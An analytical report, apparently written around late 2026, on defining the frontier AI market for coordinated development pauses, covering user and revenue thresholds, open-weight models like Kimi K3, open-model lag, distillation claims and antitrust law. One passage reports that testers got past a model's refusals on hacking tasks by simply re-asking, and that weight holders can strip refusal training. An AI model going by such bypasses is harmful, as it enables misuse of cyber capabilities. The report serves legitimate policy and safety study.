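A company that passed $500 million in sales in February would not count as large until the following January. However, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

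### The chatbot market in xAI's lawsuit

Competition law may eventually provide another definition of the market. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They accused the two companies of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was never exclusive.

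A monopoly claim against OpenAI would depend heavily on which products count as part of the chatbot market. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and OpenAI has 22 percent of users worldwide, according to Counterpoint. If the market excludes the Chinese companies and the unnamed "others", OpenAI's share rises to 31 percent. If it also excludes Meta, Google and Microsoft, on the theory that their assistants come attached to other products, the share rises to 84 percent. These groupings are only illustrations, but they show why a plaintiff would argue for a narrower market than OpenAI would.

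The case has not answered the question. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss it in late 2025, but said his order was not a judgment on the merits. On 14 September 2026 the Musk companies asked to drop their claims against Apple without disclosing any terms, as Constantin reported. Katz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the case against OpenAI continues. The court has since refused to let OpenAI see the settlement with Apple, finding it irrelevant to the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

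### Many users, little capability

The best argument for counting users is that some harms grow with the number of people exposed. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and each user has 30 conversations a month, then a billion users would receive 30,000 dangerous answers a month, while 65 million users would receive about 2,000. A regulator or an industry group worried about such answers has good reason to approach Meta before Anthropic, regardless of which company has the more capable model.

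Revenue is evidence of how much a company stands to lose by holding back. By Counterpoint's estimates, a delay that cost every company a tenth of one quarter's AI revenue would cost Anthropic about $650 million and Meta about $29 million. Anthropic might therefore need more assurance than Meta before agreeing to the same delay. AI revenue doesn't capture other reasons Meta could have to resist, such as keeping people on its social networks.

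Neither measure shows who could build a dangerous model. Four of the nine companies with at least 100 million users (ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and Microsoft) have no model in the May capability table. Anthropic had the third-best model in that table but fewer users than Tencent or Baidu. Moonshot, which released one of the most capable models of the summer, isn't named in Counterpoint's figures. If Counterpoint counted it at all, it was among the "others", which had 80 million users combined.

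The companies most closely linked to a joint slowdown are also not simply those with the most users. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of agreeing to slow development together. Two of the four have fewer than 100 million users, and Meta, which has the most, is not a defendant.

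User numbers and revenue become available even later than benchmark scores, because a company must first release the model and the DSA averages user numbers over six months. After the Commission designates a service, the company has another four months to comply. ChatGPT's search function was far above the threshold in late 2025, but OpenAI's new duties don't begin until January 2027.

### What a user threshold could hold together

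The three companies with more than 500 million users would need to value the next period at only 0.67 times the present to sustain a restraint. If they valued it at 0.95 times the present, they could tolerate a 30 percent chance of outside disruption in each period. But if they agreed not to train or release stronger models, the actual chance would be much higher, because Anthropic and SpaceXAI would both be outside the agreement. At the end of 2025, those two companies together had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI. Lowering the threshold to 100 million users would raise the required value from 0.67 to 0.89 and still exclude both.

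A revenue threshold of 10 percent works somewhat better, because it includes Anthropic and keeps the group at three. But it leaves out Meta and SpaceXAI, which had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Either could probably undo a pause in training before the members had gained much from it.

The group of three is more useful for a restraint on how companies treat their users, such as a promise not to let assistants form romantic attachments with children. Meta, OpenAI and Google have about 65 percent of the users in Counterpoint's table. A company that refused to join would put its own users at risk, but the members' users would still be protected. However, children could move to that company's assistant, and the members might then drop the promise in order to win them back.

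Members could check compliance with such a promise by opening accounts on one another's services. Checking who belongs to the group is harder, because companies report their own user numbers and conglomerates can record AI revenue under advertising or cloud services. That difficulty would matter little for Meta, OpenAI and Google at a threshold of 500 million users, since each would have to hide at least a third of its users to fall below it. It would matter much more for Microsoft at a threshold of 100 million.

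## Counting by open availability

User counts leave out everyone who runs a model without going through its developer. Since 27 July 2026, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and use it without opening an account.

For open-weight models, the market could mean either the companies that publish capable weights or everyone able to run or modify those weights. The first group is small as of the end of 2026, and nobody has a list of the second. People arguing about whether open models make restraint hopeless can easily confuse the two groups, but each group could undo quite different agreements.

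### Four publishers

A count of publishers needs a minimum score, because many organisations publish models that are far below the frontier. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test for AI agents, lists open-weight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Japanese project LLM-jp. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters.

A rule covering every company with a published model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would have included four companies in mid-August 2026: Moonshot with 57 points, Z.ai and DeepSeek with 53 each, and Alibaba with 52. A cutoff of 55 would leave only Moonshot, while a cutoff of 40 would add at least Xiaomi, which had 42 points in June. All five companies are Chinese. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Chinese companies had made the top ten open-weight models, and that the best from elsewhere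 were small models from Google and Nvidia.

Several companies publish some models but withhold their best. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, but kept the weights private. Google publishes its Gemma models but not Gemini. Alibaba published Qwen3-235B but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, an online interface to a model running on the company's own machines. Alibaba is therefore on the list because of a model that is probably not its best.

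Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but a year later it offered Muse Spark only through an API. A company can change its status faster under this definition than under any other, because it can leave the group of publishers by keeping its next model private or join in an afternoon by uploading a model's weights.

### Who can run and modify the weights

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, not counting the additional memory the model needs to run. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that K3 doesn't fit on a single Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight advanced chips. NVIDIA tested it on eight of the newer GB300s, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips to serve it efficiently.

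That rules out nearly all individuals but few large organisations. The 29 percent of the world's AI compute outside the five biggest cloud companies is equivalent to at least about 3.5 million operating H100 chips. At 64 chips per copy, those could run more than 50,000 copies of K3. People without chips can rent access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

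Smaller models spread further. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, which runs on a laptop, scored only five points lower than K3. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

Modifying a model takes more skill than running it, but several outside groups were ready to modify K3. On the day Moonshot published the weights, LMSYS (2026) reported a 12-hour training run that had raised K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43 to 77 percent. The starting score is oddly low for such a strong model, so the run is better evidence that outsiders can retrain K3 than that they improved it. Applied Compute has also trained K3 further.

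### From three months to ten

If closed developers hold back, the time they gain depends on how far open models lag behind. Published estimates of that lag vary by a factor of three.

| Measure | Date | Lag of open models (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 |
| UK government cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 |
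| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Public benchmarks, from a set of 17 | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks, from the same set | 2026 | 8–10 |

The estimates vary partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six under its stricter standard. Epoch also puts the average gap at eight points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

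The lag is longer on private benchmarks, probably because open developers do more than closed ones to raise their public scores, though technical faults may exaggerate the difference. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on third-party servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

Lags also differ by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks that require dozens of steps, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the cyber gap had narrowed. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed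 US models.

Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up faster, partly because they use different tests of when a model has caught up. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 passed scores that o1-preview had been first to reach, a lag of 4.3 months. On Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, R1 still fell short, and an updated version matched o1-preview only in May, after 8.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each era of AI as in the one before, taking 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading models of the latest era. The comparison of 17 benchmarks instead shows the gap growing since January 2025.

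All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had models as capable as today's open ones, but a restraint depends on how long open models will take to match what the leaders have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both on Epoch's scale. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out, but Moonshot and Z.ai would need nearly nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, an unusually strong Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. The forecast assumes that each company keeps improving at its recent rate.

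Companies also finish training models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public. Leaders that stopped when a model finished training would have a longer head start than one measured from its release. For a large advance in a field such as hacking, eight to ten months therefore seems a better guess than four. A small advance might give the leaders much less time.

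### Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 is the reason to doubt any estimate of a long lag. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. K3 entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Using that index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

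The ranking somewhat overstates K3's ability. Moonshot acknowledged that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and scaling01 notes that it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on a set of hard mathematics problems. K3 dropped to fourth when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later in July. But anyone who wants to run a strong model privately cannot use the three models above it, because their weights are not available.

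Moonshot first offered K3 through its own services. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published the full weights 11 days later, together with a technical report and some of its training software. Lv describes the model's licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, while Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, finds it more restrictive than the licences on the software. A more restrictive licence matters to a business that wants to sell access to K3 but would hardly deter someone who plans to commit a crime with it.

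Accounts of the training hardware also conflict. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several sources said they were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement. A person familiar with Moonshot said it could also get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented them, which is generally legal, or bought them, which would break American rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot served K3 to customers on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia makes for China, and soon ran short of capacity.

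The published figures allow a rough estimate of K3's training compute. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot trained the previous generation on 15.5 trillion tokens, as its report *Kimi K2* (2025) states. If K3 learned from the same amount of text, the first phase of training took

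6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is just below the European threshold of 10^25, which K3 would cross at 16 trillion tokens. K3 probably did cross it, since it is a much larger model and later training adds to the total. The reported hardware of 20,000 H200s suggests an upper limit. At 30 percent of full speed, these chips would take about 19 days to perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations and could perform about 9 × 10^25 in six months. Unless Moonshot used many other chips, K3 is below the American threshold of 10^26, like Moonshot's earlier models.

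### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). He alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with his account (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

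Several experts doubted the story. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* quotes Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, as saying that a few weeks was too little time to distill the data, train a model and release it. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone".

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first phase of training could have taken as little as 19 days. Cost is a better objection. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so 15.5 trillion tokens would have cost $775 million, more than a third of the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May. Moonshot can't have taken most of K3's training text from Fable. But a billion tokens would have cost only $50,000, and Moonshot could have used them in the last weeks of training to improve particular skills.

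Moonshot may also have distilled earlier models. Gordon reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of illicitly distilling its models, and The Next Web adds that Anthropic linked Alibaba to 25,000 fake accounts. But Moonshot has other explanations for its progress. It says that K3's design turns compute into capability 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. Its technical report also describes how Moonshot built nine specialised teacher models in-house and distilled their abilities into K3. Fable's outputs may have helped, but they are unlikely to account for most of K3's ability.

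### Does open release defeat restraint?

K3 strengthens an old argument against restraint by closed developers, which is that it only delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. Open developers follow a short time behind the closed ones and publish what they build, and nobody can recall published weights. If the closed developers withhold a dangerous capability, everyone will still get it after that lag, in a form that nobody can monitor.

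The claim that published models can't be recalled is sound. A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw a model. AISI points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options, and that people with the weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. But the permanence of past releases doesn't show that anyone will publish the next model.

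It is less certain that followers would keep up their pace if the leaders stopped. If followers depend on distilling the leaders' models, a pause would eventually slow them too. But as long as the strongest released models stay on sale, followers can keep learning from them until they catch up. The pause would slow only their progress from the last released model to the withheld one.

Suppose the withheld model is two months of normal progress beyond the last released one, and followers owe half their speed to distillation. They would need four months instead of two to close that gap, so withholding the model would gain only two months. The gain would be larger if the model were a bigger advance, and smaller if followers could learn from open models instead, as some already do. K3, for example, would remain available even if the leaders closed their APIs. Thinking Machines, an American company,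 used an earlier open model, Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

Followers also choose whether to publish their weights. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, was surprised that China's government allows the release of such powerful weights. He attributed this mostly to a failure to see the risks, and the rest to a shortage of chips for serving customers directly. Ball is not a neutral observer, since his employer competes with open models, but either explanation could stop applying. A company may also stop publishing if it expects to earn more by selling access, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Moonshot already charges $15 per million output tokens, compared with 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, and is reportedly preparing to go public.

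Hardware provides less protection. Few people can run K3 at home, but renting a strong open model is cheap. Epoch AI found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for its closed reference models.

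The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. Restraint by closed developers alone probably gains somewhat more time than the measured lag, and it could gain much more if a few publishers also held back.

### A withheld capability under two lags

Even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose the leading developers build a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. They agree not to release it, and use it to help defenders, who repair 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month. (Anthropic did something similar on its own when it limited Mythos to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure.)

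If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, about 4,100 of the flaws remain (10,000 × 0.8^4). After ten months, about 1,070 remain. If the followers depend on distillation, as in the earlier example, the delays become six and twelve months, and about 2,620 and 690 flaws remain. Epoch's Firefox result suggests that each repair may reveal the flaw to attackers before users have installed it, so defenders would need to distribute repairs quickly as well as write them.

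The lag also affects whether the developers keep their agreement. Suppose an open release is equally likely every month, so an average lag of four months means a 25 percent monthly chance and a lag of ten months means 10 percent. Suppose also that members notice a breach within a month and value a gain one year away at 0.8 of the same gain today, which makes d about 0.982 a month. The effective weight is then 0.982 × 0.75 = 0.74 with the four-month lag, enough to support an agreement among three equal firms, and 0.88 with the ten-month lag, enough for eight.

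Assuming a constant monthly chance of an open release is a simplification. The chance is lower in the first weeks and higher once followers are close, so the agreement would probably be firm at first and fragile later. If everyone knew exactly when open models would catch up, each member would be tempted to release its own model just before then.

### What publishers and hosts could agree on

The four publishers above 50 points would need a weight of at least 0.75 to keep an agreement not to publish stronger models. With a weight of 0.95, they could tolerate a 21 percent chance of outside disruption per period. Xiaomi, which tied with Moonshot for the best open-weight model in April, and MiniMax, which also publishes its models, could both disrupt the agreement from outside. Admitting them would raise the required weight to 0.83. Closed developers could break the agreement soonest, but most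 would give away their main source of income by publishing their models.

An agreement among publishers would aim to keep dangerous abilities where a developer can still monitor them. Anyone could still train or sell a stronger closed model. The agreement might face organised opposition. In July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed an open letter supporting open models and urging Congress not to restrict them prematurely.

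Membership is easy to check, because anyone can see which companies have published which models. A breach is just as visible, but the other members can't reverse it, since punishing the company won't make the published weights unavailable. A required delay between selling access to a model and publishing its weights would help, because outsiders could test the model while its developer could still decide not to publish the weights. Moonshot left 11 days between the two, and AISI planned to begin its own tests of K3 only after the weights were public.

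An agreement among everyone who can run the models has no realistic chance. A thousand equal hosts would need a weight of 0.999, and nobody could identify them all or see what they did on private machines. The five largest cloud companies would need a weight of only 0.80 to agree not to host a particular model. Their refusal would make the model harder to use at scale, but other chip owners could still run tens of thousands of copies.

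## Existing agreements: who was admitted and what competition law allows

Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have formed at least six groups of AI developers that share safety commitments or safety work. Most admitted companies that a government had invited or that were willing to sign, and did not apply a measured threshold of computing power, capability or users.

| Agreement | Stated scope | Companies | Notable absentees |
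|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Models more powerful than any then released | 7 in July 2023, 16 a year later | xAI, Mistral |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers committed to safety | 4 in July 2023, 6 in August 2026 | SpaceXAI, all Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | 16 in May 2024, 20 by early 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
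| Chinese industry commitments | Chinese AI companies that chose to sign | 17 in December 2024 | All American developers |
| EU code of practice | Any provider of a general-purpose model | 26 in August 2025 | Meta |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that chose to sign | 10 in November 2026 | Google, Meta |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to make AI commitments to the White House. Nine more joined over the next year, including Palantir, which doesn't train models more powerful than GPT-4 and so made promises that might never apply to it.

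The companies that signed in Seoul promised to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep within those limits. This is probably the closest any of the six groups has come to a restraint on development, but each company chooses its own limits. The commitments define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Like the EU's AI Act, they don't specify how close a match has to be.

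Under the European code, a signatory's duties depend on a compute threshold, but companies below the threshold may also sign. The 26 signatories include several tiny European firms, and the code's safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. xAI signed only that chapter. The Paris Call is looser, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and setting no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web.

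The Frontier Model Forum is the only standing organisation of the six. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that no start-ups or smaller companies belong. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has a model among the ten in Epoch's May capability table, though both could refuse to host a forbidden training run. SpaceXAI is not a member and has ample chips, so if the members paused large training runs, it could easily undermine the pause by continuing its own.

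OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft belong to all five of the groups that aren't limited to Chinese companies. Groups that admit companies based on willingness tend to include those that already accept the promises and leave out those most likely to undo them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have also made individual promises that depend on what other frontier developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its safeguards if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

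Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar clause about "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem". Under the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI's clause gives no test for who counts as a frontier developer, and counting more companies makes the clause easier to trigger. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing the kind of system the clause covers within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three rivals (1 − 0.9^3) and 69 percent with eleven. OpenAI's other conditions would still have to be met, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are.

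A wider reading of "frontier" has the opposite effect on a promise to pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of doing so, the condition would be met 41 percent of the time with four rivals and 13 percent with nine. A company that read "frontier" widely in both cases could lower its safeguards more easily and would rarely have to pause. Naming the relevant companies in advance would prevent this.

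OpenAI's Charter makes a vaguer promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter doesn't define such a project or "close". Felstead adds that OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, and competition law might treat the resulting agreement as an unlawful restriction of output.

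### Unlawful in itself or judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Under the stricter of two approaches, courts treat bare agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se. This means that a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't excuse it by showing they had good reasons.

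Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the companies have market power, often by defining a relevant market and calculating their shares of it. Market definition is largely irrelevant under the per se rule.

A joint pause in AI development looks like a limit on output. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to pause would risk per se treatment, but courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of arrangement. They have also declined when a product can't exist without some cooperation, as when sports teams agree on the rules of the game. The first exception might help, because judges have little experience of AI pauses. The second is a poor fit, because companies already develop and sell AI models without an agreement to pause.

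Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said competition was forcing them to release models too soon.

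Felstead suggests that this case may differ because an AI catastrophe would largely harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. A court might be more lenient for that reason. But the reasoning in the engineers' case doesn't depend on who gets hurt, and a bridge collapse can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers are notified and stop working on similar models. Work resumes when the developers have investigated the danger and met set safety thresholds. Felstead considered the antitrust risk of four versions of the scheme.

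| Version | What binds the companies | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, with possible per se treatment |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one outside auditor | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None from complying |

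Under the mutual auditor compromise, developers sign nothing with each other, and an independent auditor applying fixed tests would have little room to favour anyone. However, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, as a joint limit on output would. Felstead considers the arrangement easier to defend than a direct contract, but not legally safe.

Felstead lists the features that make a pause hold: commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection. These features are also evidence of an unlawful agreement. Developers who gave up monitoring to reduce their legal risk would take longer to notice breaches, which might make the pause much more fragile.

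### The problem with a narrow market

A small group of developers is easier to organise, but if the market contains few other companies, the group controls most of it. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow down, and a court judged the agreement by its effects. By Counterpoint's estimates for early 2026, the four companies have 44 percent of users and 74 percent of AI revenue. If the market included only developers within six or seven points of the leader in Epoch's May table, Meta would be the only competitor outside the agreement.

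The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in late 2024. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally did not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. A research collaboration could also qualify for this treatment if at least three independent rivals had the assets and incentive to do similar research. Neither rule protected agreements that were illegal per se.

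A joint restraint needs almost the opposite. It will probably fail if three independent rivals can and would do the research its members have given up. Without such rivals, it may hold, but the members will have eliminated competition for as long as it lasts.

The members could argue that, for legal purposes, the market is wider than their group. A company that can't train the next frontier model may still compete for today's customers, so five companies could be enough to maintain a pause even if dozens compete to sell AI services. But a plaintiff could answer that the pause restricts competition to develop the next generation of models. The members' explanation of why they invited only five companies would then be useful evidence against them.

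Market shares may also be a poor guide in an industry that changes this fast. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, urged the agencies not to rely on snapshots of market share when judging collaborations in such industries. Google's swings on the Artificial Analysis index in 2026 show how quickly positions can change. However, a pause would tend to preserve companies' relative positions, so a snapshot taken at its start could stay accurate for longer than usual.

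Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August FTC chair Andrew Ferguson saw healthy competition among language model developers, citing nearly weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A coordinated slowdown would reduce the releases he cited as evidence. Vipra and Korinek thought less competition might benefit safety, but they also warned that concentration could bring higher prices, greater influence over regulators, and widespread failures if much of the economy relies on a few models.

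### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a similar distinction. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object, meaning by their nature, and agreements that do so by effect. Its examples include agreements that limit production or technical development. A pause in training could fall under either.

The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to limit technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean emissions more thoroughly than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers who agreed to slow development would say that they were holding back a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers had held back a beneficial one. That difference is important, but it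 would mainly help the developers justify restricting competition rather than show that they hadn't restricted it.

European law leaves more room to justify an agreement than the American per se rule does. Even an agreement that restricts competition by object can in principle qualify for an exemption if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, and restricts no more than necessary. The agreement must also leave competition in a substantial part of the market, which is harder when the market is defined narrowly. If the market were defined as frontier models, a pause that covered every developer able to train one would have trouble meeting that condition.

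The EU automatically exempts many joint research projects between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 percent. The four companies in the example above exceed that share, whether measured by users or by revenue, and the exemption doesn't cover agreements to limit output. An American exemption wouldn't protect them in Europe, so a worldwide pause would have to be lawful under both American and EU law.

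### Six days from essay to lawsuit

American developers faced the legal risk almost as soon as they discussed a slowdown in public. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class on 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and the other executives replied. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

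The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Four executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily committed to anything, and American courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A signed pause with inspections would give the plaintiffs a much easier case.

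The potential damages could deter companies with a small share of the market in particular from joining. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown cost them 5 percent of what they paid in that time. The loss is $120 million, which American law triples to $360 million. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount, however small the company. That is more than SpaceXAI's quarterly AI revenue, which is roughly $290 million by Counterpoint's figures. The number of subscribers and the size of the loss are invented for illustration.

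Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Each position may be reasonable for different activities, since exchanging test methods is much less risky than agreeing on a release date.

Lawyers' caution seems to restrict even limited cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation, according to Just Security. They hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole said that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. If so, antitrust caution indirectly shortens how long a restraint among American companies could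 last.

Rivalry may also explain some of the reluctance. Just Security acknowledges this but calls antitrust fears a central factor. Two members of the Law Reform Institute wrote the analysis, and the institute advised the sponsors of an antitrust exemption bill, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Meserole's testimony is stronger evidence, though legal risk is also a convenient explanation for companies that don't want to cooperate.

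### The exemption proposed in 2026

Members of Congress tried more than once in 2026 to protect safety agreements from antitrust law. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill. On 23 July, Latta and three colleagues from both parties and both chambers introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

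The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance on listed AI security risks, which include weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to give the Department of Justice written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval.

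The House Rules Committee's June *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) was more cautious than the July bill, which explicitly protects the agreement to delay. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, and required notice to the FTC as well.

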